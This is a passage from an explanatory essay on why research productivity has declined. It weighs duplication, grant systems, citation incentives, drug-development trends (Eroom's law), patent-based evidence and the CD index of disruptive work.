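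Suppose a field has 100 open problems, and each researcher picks one at random and solves it. Ten researchers will solve about 9.6 different problems on average, and 20 will solve about 18.2. Doubling the workforce nearly doubles the results, which corresponds to a duplication parameter λ of about 0.93. But 100 researchers will solve about 63 problems and 200 will solve about 87, so doubling the workforce adds only 37%, and λ is about 0.45.

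In this example, duplication depends on the number of researchers per problem. If the number of open problems doubles along with the workforce, the number of solutions doubles too. A field that is running out of good problems will therefore have more duplication even if nobody joins it, so depletion can be mistaken for crowding.

Competition for patents can make duplication worse. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million both to its owner and to society, and each company that spends $30 million has a 60% chance of making the invention. If a rival joins the first company, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 60% to 84%, so the rival's research adds $24 million of expected value to society. But if each company is equally likely to get the patent when both succeed, the rival has a 42% chance of getting it. The rival therefore expects to gain $42 million, so it spends $30 million on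 research that adds only $24 million of value. Repeated work can still be useful, since a second laboratory may find an error in the first one's result or reach the same goal by a cheaper method.

Economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and the example with 100 problems suggests that no single value will fit every field, or even one field at different times. Estimates from a sudden expansion can also be biased, because a hiring surge may bring in weaker researchers as well as increase duplication. An economist who ignored the change in ability would attribute the whole fall in output per person to duplication and underestimate λ.

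### Telling duplication from lower ability and rising difficulty

Ekerdt and Wu distinguish selection, which depends on the share of people who do research, from duplication, which depends on the total number of researchers. Duplication would therefore keep getting worse in a growing population even if the share stayed the same. They add that only selection widens the spread of researchers' pay. This is true in their model, but more duplication through patent races could also widen it, because the winner gets everything.

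The growth forecast does not depend on how much of the remaining decline is due to duplication. Long-run growth is λ times population growth divided by β. In the slides' example, β is 0.93 if λ is 1 and about 0.47 if λ is 0.5. Halving λ also halves β, so the forecast is 1.08% either way. Whether the decline comes from duplication or harder problems still matters to anyone trying to speed up research, because better coordination could reduce duplication but would not make the remaining problems easier.

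To measure the three effects separately, economists would need records that follow individual researchers before and after an expansion, along with early test scores and the dates of competing discoveries.

| Observation | Lower average ability | Duplication | Rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of established researchers after a hiring surge | No change | Falls at once | Falls gradually as ideas accumulate |
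| Newcomers' early test scores | Fall | No change | No change |
| Near-simultaneous discoveries per researcher | No change | Increase | No change, unless good problems run short |
| Research productivity once the number of researchers stops growing | Stops falling | Stops falling | Keeps falling as long as ideas accumulate |

The output of established researchers is especially useful evidence because their ability does not change when other people join the field. Their output could still fall for reasons other than crowding if they lose time to training newcomers or lose funding to newcomers' projects.

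## Funding, incentives and regulation

Researchers may also achieve less because of how funders, universities and governments organise their work. A biologist might spend months on a grant application that fails, pick a safe topic to protect their career, or wait years for permission to start a trial. Economists can treat the lost research as institutional drag, which lowers the scale factor δ in the idea production function.

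Scientists complain about funding, incentives and regulation, often with good reason, but a bad system does not by itself cause a continuing decline. If paperwork had always taken up 40% of scientists' time, they would discover less than they could, but the paperwork would not affect the trend. It lowers research productivity further only while its share of their time is rising, and that share cannot rise for ever. Paperwork could explain the whole 41-fold fall in US research productivity only if it had cut a 40-hour research week to about one hour.

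However, a system whose rules stay the same can do more harm as the number of researchers grows. If a funder pays for 100 projects a year, 100 applications fail when 200 researchers apply, and 900 fail when 1,000 apply. This seems to be happening. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, reports that funding has grown more slowly than the research community and that grant success rates are falling in most countries.

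### Grant selection

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the results.

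*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more patient funding leads to more discoveries of this kind. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds biomedical scientists for five years at a time and usually renews their funding at least once. It funds people rather than projects, so scientists can abandon an idea that isn't working. A typical NIH grant pays for a project planned in advance and is hard to renew if the project fails.

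The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with NIH-funded scientists from a pool of 393 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose records before appointment most resembled the HHMI group's. HHMI scientists later published 39% more papers than similar NIH-funded scientists, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also changed topics more and worked on newer ones.

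Azoulay and colleagues report that the HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and take this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the share of such papers hardly changed. Their change of topics is better evidence that they were exploring.

HHMI also gives its scientists generous budgets, which could explain why they published more, but less obviously why a larger share of their papers became major successes. Selection is harder to rule out, because HHMI's judges may have recognised promise that did not yet show in publication records.

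Even if patient funding caused the whole difference, the study would show only that NIH grants could work better. It compares two funders over the same years, so it can't show whether NIH grants used to work better. Grants could have contributed to the decline only if researchers came to depend on them more or reviewers became more cautious. Sobkowicz reports that competitive grants are now the main source of research money in many countries, which is some evidence of greater dependence. He also cites a field experiment in which reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, but one experiment can't show whether reviewers were more open to novelty 50 years ago.

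Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) also cites estimates that scientists spend nearly half their time applying for grants. The essay compares the process to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize, so the applicants' combined effort can use up most of the grants' value.

If grant-writing had grown from nothing to half of all research time over the 73 years of the US decline, it would have halved research productivity. This would account for about 1 percentage point of the 5.1% yearly fall. The actual contribution must be smaller, because companies do most American research and rarely depend on grants.

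### Which scientists get the money

Funders can also waste money by giving it to the wrong scientists. To estimate how much is wasted, economists need to know what each scientist could do with more funding, which nobody can observe directly.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey to infer how productive professors expect to be. It asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administration. A professor who expects to discover a lot with an extra dollar of funding should be willing to give up more salary for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents for a dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative duties.

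The answers imply that, within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Better researchers tend to get more money and time, but the match is far from perfect. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that the best possible allocation of the same resources would raise scientific output by about 160%. To get the same increase without changing who gets what, funders would have to spend about 40% more.

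They call these figures plausible upper bounds. The survey's choices were hypothetical, and the method measures what professors believe about their own productivity, so it can't distinguish overconfident professors from highly productive ones.

A gain of 160% means science now produces 1/2.6 of what it could. If funders had allocated funding perfectly in the 1930s and their allocation had since worsened to today's level, that would account for 1.3 percentage points of the yearly fall. Combined with the loss of half of all research time to grant-writing, it would make research about five times less productive, which is roughly the decline institutions would have to cause if research were not getting harder.

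But this total assumes that in the 1930s nobody wrote grant applications and funders never misjudged anyone. It also applies results about professors to the whole economy, and it probably counts some losses twice, since the 160% already includes gains from using researchers' time better. Institutions could therefore explain an important part of the decline, but they could replace difficulty as the explanation only under very generous assumptions.

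### Careers and citations

Universities often judge scientists by how many other papers cite their work. The economists Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argued in 2020 that this has turned scientists away from new ideas. Unlike a paper on an established topic, a paper on a new idea has almost no audience of researchers who might cite it, and if the idea succeeds, many of the citations go to the people who refine it later.

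An essay in UnHerd (2023) adds that ideas with a great future can at first look nearly identical to those with none. Someone has to try the bad ideas to find the good ones, but scientists who need citations would rather leave that to others. *Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) similarly suggests that giving credit through citations may overcrowd established fields.

UnHerd quotes research by Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues, who found that biomedical scientists choosing which chemical relationships to study tend to stay close to molecules already known to be important, and that their choices "have become more conservative over time". Either citation incentives or a growing number of important molecules, each raising questions worth answering, would produce this pattern.

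The timing of the decline does not fit well with citation counting as a main cause. Citation databases date from the 1960s, and the h-index, a popular score based on citations, dates only from 2005. In that case the decline should have become steeper as citation counting spread, but US research productivity fell much faster between the 1960s and the 1980s than over the next two decades. New science also takes years to affect the economy, so the early decline is even harder to attribute to citation counting.

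Established scientists can hold a field back too. Works in Progress reports that when an eminent life scientist dies unexpectedly, the scientist's collaborators publish less, while newcomers enter the field and produce an unusually large share of its influential work. Because these deaths are unplanned, this is fairly good evidence that the scientist's presence had kept people or ideas out. But eminent scientists have always defended their theories, so this too could explain a decline only if it had become more common.

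### Attention in crowded fields

Even a scientist with a secure job and ample funding needs other people to notice a new idea. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that getting a new idea noticed becomes harder as a field grows. According to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay, they analysed 90 million papers and used citations to measure how far new ones spread within their fields. In fields with more research activity, new papers spread less and the canon became harder to challenge.

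If each scientist can read 200 papers a year, a typical paper in a field that publishes 1,000 a year reaches one scientist in five. According to the immunologist's essay, most disciplines have grown about 16-fold over 50 years. After that much growth, the field would publish 16,000 papers a year, and a typical paper would reach one scientist in 80. Scientists who cannot keep up cite famous works, and a new idea may never have enough readers at once to start a debate.

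This could produce a continuing decline even if universities and funders never changed how they work, because the loss grows with the number of papers. The loss acts like duplication in the idea production function, so slower growth in the number of papers would slow the decline.

However, large fields also tend to be old, and their easy discoveries may have already been made. Sobkowicz attributes the same finding partly to the knowledge burden. Citations cannot show which explanation is correct, because a field's most-cited papers may stay on top either by crowding out better ideas or by being right. Comparing equally old fields with very different numbers of papers would be more informative, especially if the comparison measured results such as cures or working devices.

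### Eroom's law

Drug development is a hard case because regulation, company strategy and the biology of disease all affect its research productivity. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three co-authors showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010, it had fallen about a hundredfold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* cites their figures of 40 new drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and 0.7 in the early 2000s.

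The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year while companies spent ever more on research. Some of that spending went on higher pay. The spending figures in Eroom's law are adjusted for inflation but not for wages.

Meanwhile, many of the tools of drug research became far cheaper. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell, in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, notes that the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than that of computing. Something must have more than cancelled out these gains. The 2012 paper proposed four causes:

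| Cause | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than the Beatles" | A new drug has to beat the effective old ones, as if every new song had to beat the Beatles and their records were free | Depletion |
| Cautious regulator | Regulators respond to safety failures with stricter requirements and seldom relax them | Regulation |
| Throwing money at it | Companies try to get ahead of rivals by adding staff and projects | Management |
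| Brute force | Companies screen huge numbers of molecules against single biological targets and overestimate how well this predicts effects in patients | Management |

The first cause, competition from older drugs, grows as successful drugs lose their patents. Generic copies often end up selling for around a tenth of the brand-name price. Generics filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90%. Scientists discovered nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a company entering either field today competes with drugs that already work and cost very little.

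Scannell argues that chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds and that plenty of biological targets remain untried. But diseases that are both easy to treat and still profitable have run short, so companies have moved on to conditions such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where they have had much less success.

The move also left companies with less reliable ways to predict whether a drug will work. Before testing a drug on patients, companies test it in animals, cells or computer models. For bacterial infections and high blood pressure, the animal tests predicted human results well and helped companies find good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, which left little reason to look for more, and the diseases that remain are the ones for which the tests predict badly.

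It is hard to make up for a bad test by screening more drug candidates. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 works. If a good test passes every working drug and 1% of the others, about 1 in 11 of the drugs that reach patients will work. If a bad test passes every working drug and 10% of the others, only about 1 in 100 will. Screening ten times as many candidates with the bad test finds ten times as many working drugs, but it also sends ten times as many useless ones into expensive human trials, so each trial is no more likely to succeed.

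Companies have little incentive to develop better tests, because once one company has shown in patients that a mechanism works, its rivals can use the result for free, whereas a new molecule can have a strong patent. As of 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen using tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Better management might help a little, but it would not change these incentives.

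Regulation has probably contributed to the decline as well, although the size of its effect is hard to estimate. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors could try new drugs on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable, which may have been very productive. An approval today also comes with different evidence from one in the 1960s, so counting the two as equal may exaggerate the decline. A single new requirement would raise costs only once, so to cause 60 years of steady decline, regulators would have to keep adding requirements, as the 2012 paper suggests they did. But research productivity in computer chips fell almost as fast without any equivalent of the FDA, so a decline of this size can happen without strict regulation.

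### Drug approvals since 2010

The decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's main drug centre averaged about 47 new drug approvals a year between 2016 and 2025, roughly twice the earlier rate. It approved 46 in 2025.

Spending rose more slowly than approvals. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* puts the increase in spending from 2008 to 2019 at 26% to 28%, depending on the survey. If approvals doubled over about the same period, approvals per dollar rose roughly 1.6-fold. They would still be at about one-sixtieth of their 1950 level. The improvement is probably a little smaller, because the spending figures are adjusted for medical prices, which rose faster than prices in general.

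The new drugs also treat fewer people. Half of the drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were for rare diseases. Scannell attributes the recovery to genetics, which lets researchers identify patients whose illness has the same simple cause and build tests that predict what will help them. This has worked much less well for common diseases in which no single gene matters much.

If Scannell is right, drug companies became more productive by moving into a newly opened field, as we would expect if the old fields were depleted. But regulators may have helped too. Of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, 33 went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review.

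More recent figures suggest the recovery has stalled. Approvals have shown no upward trend since 2017, while costs have kept rising. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* estimates that 20 large companies spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, including the cost of failures, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. Seventeen of the 20 increased their research spending, although they had fewer drugs in late-stage development.

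Expected financial returns, however, have risen. Deloitte expects these companies to earn 7.0% a year on their late-stage drugs, up from 5.9% in the previous year's estimate. Most of that return comes from GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Without them, the expected return fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. A count of approvals gives the same weight to a drug for millions of people with obesity as to one for a few hundred people with a rare disorder, so it can understate a large success. But returns depend on prices and competition as well as scientific progress, and one very profitable class of drugs does not show that other drugs have become easier to find.

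### Similar declines in different countries

Research productivity fell at almost the same average rate among the German firms that Boeing and Hünermund studied as in the United States, and it has also fallen in industries as different as chips, corn and drugs. If national institutions were the main cause, the rate should differ more between countries with different universities, funders and regulators.

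Similar declines across countries are only limited evidence against an institutional cause. When growth is steady, measured research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. The declines may therefore be similar only because governments and companies increased their research budgets at similar rates, even if productivity fell for different reasons in each country.

Defenders of the institutional explanation can also reply that institutions have converged. Many countries now rely on competitive grants, and scientists everywhere try to publish in the same journals and collect citations. Swiss and American drug companies alike must satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States. If everyone adopted the same harmful practices, productivity could fall everywhere.

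Convergence explains universities better than it explains companies, because engineers at TSMC do not need citations to keep their jobs and Intel does not need a grant committee's approval for its chip designs. Works in Progress suggests that the two are linked by a shift in research from corporate laboratories to universities. American universities had about 80,000 teaching staff in the 1930s and have more than 1.5 million today, while the major corporate laboratories have declined. If academic research is less useful than the work those laboratories did, the shift would have lowered research productivity year after year, even if neither kind of institution got worse. However, the number of teaching staff is a poor measure of research, and the shift cannot easily explain a decline within chip companies that greatly expanded their own research.

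Countries adopted competitive grants and citation scores at different times, which makes a better test possible. If these practices caused the decline, research productivity should have started falling later in countries that adopted them later, and it should have fallen in universities before it fell in industry. Countries that returned to long-term funding should have recovered some of the loss.

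## From ideas to economic growth

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the flow of ideas from growth in output, so their measure would fall if each idea contributed less to growth, even if researchers had as many ideas as ever.

### When inventions go unused

The usual assumption, that output grows as fast as the number of ideas, comes from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model. In it, each idea is a blueprint for a new kind of equipment, and each new kind adds to output without making the others less useful, so pass-through (θ) equals 1. Fort and colleagues point out that Romer left for later work the possibility that some kinds of equipment replace others or depend on them.

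An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives an example of how the assumption could fail. Suppose breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't plant them because they haven't heard of them or think switching is too risky. If the seeds improve by 2% a year and every farmer buys the latest variety, yields grow by 2%. If farmers stop buying new seed for half the land, growth drops to about 1%. Measured research productivity halves, although the breeders are doing the same work as before.

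A constant delay would not have this effect. If farmers always planted ten-year-old varieties, yields would be lower but would still grow by 2% a year. For weak adoption to explain decades of decline, it would have to keep getting weaker. Weak adoption also can't explain the steep fall in research productivity in chips, because the number of transistors on a new chip does not depend on how many customers buy it.

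### Four meanings of "harder to find"

To find out which step has weakened, Fort and colleagues count ideas by patents and link the patents to Census Bureau records of private nonfarm US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, inflation-adjusted research spending in their data nearly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. This is the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues start from.

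They test four things that "ideas are getting harder to find" could mean:

| Possible meaning | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The average research dollar yields fewer ideas | Patents per dollar of research | Rose to about 1.5 times the initial level |
| An extra research dollar yields less than it used to | Percentage rise in a firm's patents when its research rises by 1% | Rose from 0.26 to 0.48 |
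| Firms have fewer ideas regardless of what they spend | Changes in patenting common to all firms, after adjusting for research | Clear decline in 2 of 18 versions |
| Ideas do less for growth | Link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker | No weakening |

The rise in patents per dollar would be larger if spending were divided by skilled wages instead of consumer prices. Citations per dollar also rose. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose sharply during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but in the final period, 2007–11, they were still above their starting level. Asterisk, citing a 2025 draft, describes this as a threefold increase, which makes the trend sound steadier than it was.

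These ratios cover only firms in the government's research surveys. Until 1992 the surveys covered mainly large manufacturers, and they later added many small firms and service companies. If the added firms obtained more patents per dollar than those already covered, the ratio could have risen without any firm becoming better at research.

The second test is less exposed to this problem because it compares each firm with itself at different times. It measures an elasticity, the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1% change in research. An elasticity of 0.26 means that a firm with twice as much accumulated research obtained about 20% more patents, and an elasticity of 0.48 means that it obtained about 39% more. The final figure is slightly higher, at 0.51, in the study's appendix. Both elasticities are below 1, so each firm still faces diminishing returns when it expands its research,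 but the returns diminish less sharply than before.

The third test is harder to interpret. Its most direct version compares patents with research spending and shows one of the two declines, with patents growing much more slowly than the firms' research and the rising elasticity would predict. Fort and colleagues accept that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain.

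However, the decline in the common term may partly reflect the rising elasticity. The common term is the change in patenting that the equation predicts for a firm with almost no research. If the line relating patents to research becomes steeper but still passes through the typical firm, it starts lower, so a rising elasticity tends to lower this prediction. A typical firm may therefore obtain as many patents as before even though the common term has fallen.

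### Why listed and manufacturing firms mislead

Kortum built his model of depletion partly to explain why patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues find that patents per dollar also fell among publicly listed companies, but not when they include other firms.

Listed companies became less representative. Their share of the US patents in the study fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share of patents fell much more, from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%. By then, firms in software, telecommunications and other information businesses accounted for 37% of breakthroughs.

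Some of this shift happened because companies changed category in the official statistics. A manufacturer that closes its American factories but keeps its designers may become a wholesaler or a professional-services firm. An economist who studied only manufacturers would then count fewer inventions, even if the same designers were still producing them.

This is a good objection to Bloom and colleagues' firm-level evidence, which comes from listed companies and manufacturers, but it does not affect their results for chips, crops or medicine. Even among listed companies, citations and breakthroughs per research dollar rose, so the choice of firms matters most for simple patent counts.

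### From patents to sales

Fort and colleagues find no sign that each patent does less than it used to for the firm that owns it. Such a decline could explain why growth is slow even if firms obtain more patents for their money. In 1977–82, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. Most of the increase came early, with no clear trend afterwards.

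They also split the sales growth of patenting firms into a part that goes with growth in patents, a part that goes with employment, and a remainder. The figures are approximate percentages over five years:

| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
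| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The high figure for 1987–92 is partly artificial, because the economic census began to include finance in 1992. Over the whole period, patents account for 19 of the 70 points of growth, or 27%.

"Everything else" contributed 37 points in the 20 years to 2002 but only 4 points in the next 15 years. That drop helps to explain why growth slowed, but not why growth from patents failed to speed up. Patents contributed about half a point a year both before and after 2002, although firms were spending far more on research by the end of the period.

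Fort and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, research may raise the number of new patents without making the stock of patents grow faster in percentage terms. Second, important discoveries come in unpredictable bursts. Third, the study counts only sales by American establishments, although many firms now invent in the United States and manufacture abroad.

### More patents but smaller steps

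The first of these reasons matters most for the dispute with Bloom and colleagues. If 10% growth in patents always goes with the same percentage growth in sales, a firm with 1,000 patents needs 100 new ones to get the sales growth that a firm with 100 patents gets from 10. A stable link between the two growth rates therefore means that each new patent adds a smaller percentage to sales as the firm's stock of patents grows.

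Across the whole economy, too, exponential growth can become more expensive even while patents become cheaper to produce. Suppose the stock of patents triples while patents per research dollar rise 1.5-fold. Patents per dollar would have had to triple as well for each dollar to keep enlarging the stock by the same percentage. They reached only half that level, so research productivity halved, which implies a difficulty parameter β of about 0.6.

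Whether the two studies conflict depends on how much each patent raises productivity. If every patent raises it by the same percentage, as an idea does by Bloom and colleagues' definition, patents per dollar directly measure research productivity. The 1.5-fold rise would then mean that ideas had become easier to find and that something else was holding back growth. If each patent adds a smaller percentage than the last, as in Charles Jones's cookbook model, both studies can be right.

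Fort and colleagues reply that the economy does not look like it is running out of ideas, because the total stock of patents has grown faster since the 1970s, though with large swings. But if research productivity had stayed constant, the stock's growth rate would have risen about as much as research spending, which nearly tripled. Their estimates of growth from patents show no such rise. They have good evidence that firms do not get fewer patents for their money, but this does not refute the claim that steady percentage growth requires more and more research.

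### Higher returns and faster obsolescence

Productivity data, like patent counts, provide evidence that research has become more useful to the companies that pay for it. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) measured research's effect on productivity directly, using Census data on manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018. They chose manufacturing because its productivity is relatively easy to measure. In their first period, which ended in 1991, doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 0.7% higher productivity a year later. From 2008 to 2018, the figure was 1.3%.

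These effects are small, but they apply to all of a firm's output, which is usually much larger than its research budget. The return on an extra dollar of research is the elasticity multiplied by the ratio of sales to accumulated research. Under the common assumption that research loses 15% of its value a year, the return rose from 8.8% to 23.5% a year.

This is puzzling because companies should keep expanding research until the return on another dollar is no higher than its cost. That cost includes interest and the value the research loses each year. Real interest rates fell, and tax credits made research cheaper. Ando and colleagues found little sign that research budgets had become harder to adjust or that employers competed less for researchers. They concluded by elimination that research must be losing its value faster.

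Knowledge loses commercial value when a rival produces something better, which Ando and colleagues call obsolescence. For example, Nokia stopped developing low-end smartphones when it could not match products from Apple and Google. Ando and colleagues estimated the rate of obsolescence from how strongly firms reduced their own research when rivals spent more. The rate rose from about 12% a year in the first period they studied to 32% in the last.

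Faster obsolescence makes it harder to build up useful knowledge. A company that spends $10 million a year can maintain research worth about $83 million if 12% becomes obsolete each year, but only $31 million if 32% does. In a July 2025 version of their study, Ando and colleagues give this as one reason better research need not produce faster productivity growth.

Company returns can also exceed the gain to the economy. Suppose one company sells software that makes its customers 10% more productive, and a rival then takes all of those customers with software that makes them 12% more productive. The customers are only about 2% more productive than they were with the old software. Charles Jones reports that TFP growth in US manufacturing fell from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards. Companies' returns to research were rising in the same sector.

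But obsolescence probably explains only part of the higher returns. If the obsolescence rate rose from 12% to 32%, the return estimates should use those rates instead of a constant 15%. The figures that Ando and colleagues give for different rates then imply that returns rose by more than 40 percentage points, from about 8% to about 50%, and faster obsolescence accounts for about 20 of those points. The obsolescence estimates are also imprecise, and they fell to 8% in the 1990s before rising sharply.

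Ando and colleagues add that if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and spent less. This is not a strong argument, because a more expensive improvement can still be worth paying for in a growing market, as in Kortum's model.

### Markets that fail to reward or spread ideas

The benefits of research also vary widely between firms. In the manufacturing data from Ando and colleagues, research had about twice as much effect on productivity at the largest firm in each industry as elsewhere, and almost no effect at firms with fewer than 100 employees. If the best firms do not grow and the others do not catch up, inventions may do little for the economy as a whole.

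An economy can become more productive without new inventions if workers move to more productive firms. Suppose two firms each employ half the workers in an industry. One produces 100 units per worker and the other 200, so the average is 150. If the more productive firm expands to employ three quarters of the workers, the average rises to 175. Economists call this an improvement in allocative efficiency. If more productive firms stop gaining workers and customers, the economy loses this source of growth.

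According to Asterisk, Ryan Decker and three co-authors found that productivity at the average US firm grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates considered the related problem that firms behind their industry's leader now catch up more slowly. In their model, slower catch-up explains almost all of the decline in business dynamism, which includes the entry of new firms and competition between existing ones.

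Akcigit and Ates interpret slower catch-up as slower diffusion of knowledge. Asterisk objects that lagging firms could fail to catch up for other reasons. Leaders might use their market power against competitors, regulations might protect the leaders, or investors might have become worse at finding promising firms.

Some of these explanations have more support than others. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research linking slower growth in the labour supply to fewer start-ups, and other research showing that market leaders tend to have more political connections and innovate less. It also cites a study in which Alex Tabarrok and Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, found that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in dynamism.

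The patent data fit this account only in part. Patenting firms grew faster than other firms from 1987 to 2002, but then lost this advantage and had fallen behind by the 2010s. The share of breakthroughs from firms with more than 10,000 employees also rose again, from 59% in the 1990s to about 70%, which Fort and colleagues suggest could help these firms exclude competitors. Yet markets still rewarded invention, since among patenting firms, those whose patenting grew faster also increased their sales faster.

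The 2025 draft by Fort and colleagues contained one sign of weaker rewards. An increase in a firm's research raised the number of its patents by more than before, but raised their estimated stock-market value by less. This result concerns how value changes with research, so it does not establish Asterisk's interpretation that the average patent became less valuable. The 2026 version does not report this result.

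Timing is a bigger problem for the market explanation. The decline in knowledge diffusion that Akcigit and Ates describe came after 1980, but much of the fall in US research productivity came earlier. Market barriers could have contributed to the recent slowdown, but they don't explain well a decline that began decades before.

### Are patents a good measure of ideas?

Companies keep many inventions secret and cannot patent others. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find, but they argue that the steady link between patents and growth makes this less of a concern. However, that link shows only that patents still matter, and it provides little evidence about what happened to unpatented ideas.

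Companies may also patent a larger share of their inventions. If a firm makes 100 inventions a year and patents 60 of them instead of 40, its patents rise 1.5-fold without any increase in ideas. That rise is as large as the increase in patents per dollar in the study. Changes in patent law could encourage companies to patent more, as could collecting patents for use against competitors.

Fort and colleagues reply that their elasticity estimates adjust for changes that affect all firms equally, such as a more lenient patent office. They also argue that if patents were getting worse, they should have a weaker link to growth and receive fewer citations. This second argument is fairly convincing about quality. The adjustment, however, does not apply to the simple ratio of patents to spending, and it would not remove the effect of a change that mainly affected firms with large research budgets.

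The estimates also do not show that research caused the extra patents or growth. A successful product might lead a firm to both hire more researchers and file more patents. Fort and colleagues answer that such events would have had to become more important over time to produce a rising elasticity, which would be hard to reconcile with ideas getting harder to find. But firms that fear lawsuits might increasingly expand their research and patent defensively at the same time, which would raise the elasticity without making ideas easier to find.

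To address causation, Ando and colleagues used changes in research tax credits to predict each firm's research spending, and again found a rising effect on productivity. This is weaker evidence of causation than it appears, because the prediction also uses the firm's usual level of research, and firms that always do a lot of research may be more productive for other reasons.

### Could weaker spillovers be difficulty in another form?

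Fort and colleagues suggest that spillovers, the benefits a firm gets from other firms' ideas, may have weakened. This would lower growth in the "everything else" part of their estimates. If spillovers weakened because companies got better at keeping competitors from using their ideas, the cause would be a market problem.

But spillovers could also weaken because ideas were becoming harder to find or use. Inventors might have already made the discoveries that help many industries, leaving ideas useful only to the firm that develops them, which would be a form of depletion. Or other firms might need so much specialised knowledge to use a discovery that few could benefit from it, which would be a form of the knowledge burden. In either case, a firm could obtain as many patents as before and gain as much from each, while the economy gained less. The study does not separate these possibilities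 from weaker competition.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen found in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* that spillovers in the 2010s were about as large as in the mid-1980s. Society's return on an extra dollar of research rose from about three times the firm's own return to about four times. These results are evidence against weaker spillovers of either kind, but they come from listed companies and may not hold for the rest of the economy.

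Bloom and Charles Jones also commented on the 2026 study before its release, but Fort and colleagues do not report their comments. In a separate paper, Charles Jones maintains that ideas are getting harder to find in an important sense. He acknowledges, however, that economists "do not have great measures of ideas themselves" and that some ideas are far bigger than others.

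## Citation measures of disruptive work

Most scientific discoveries never become patents, so patent counts are poor evidence on whether science itself has slowed. Researchers in scientometrics instead study how later authors cite a piece of work. Their best-known finding is that papers and patents have become far less "disruptive" since the mid-twentieth century. This evidence does not rely on prices, markets or productivity statistics, so it is a useful check on the economists' results. However, it requires accurate citation records, and critics argue that gaps in those records produced most of the decline.

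### How the CD index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the CD (consolidating/disruptive) index in 2017. They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing the earlier work, but tend to cite both when the discovery builds on that work.

To score a paper, researchers usually look at everything published in the next five years that cites either the paper or any work in its reference list. They sort these later papers into three groups:

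- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its references, or both within five years of its publication. Four cite only the paper, two cite the paper and one of its references, and four cite only the references. The paper's score is (4 − 2) / 10, or 0.2. It would score 1 if all ten cited only the paper, and −1 if all ten cited both the paper and its references.

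If the database has lost the paper's reference list, the two later papers that cited both the paper and its references appear to cite the paper alone, so F rises to six and B falls to zero. The four papers that cited only the references drop out because the database no longer connects them to the paper. The score becomes 6/6, or 1. Any paper with no recorded references scores 1 once a later paper cites it.

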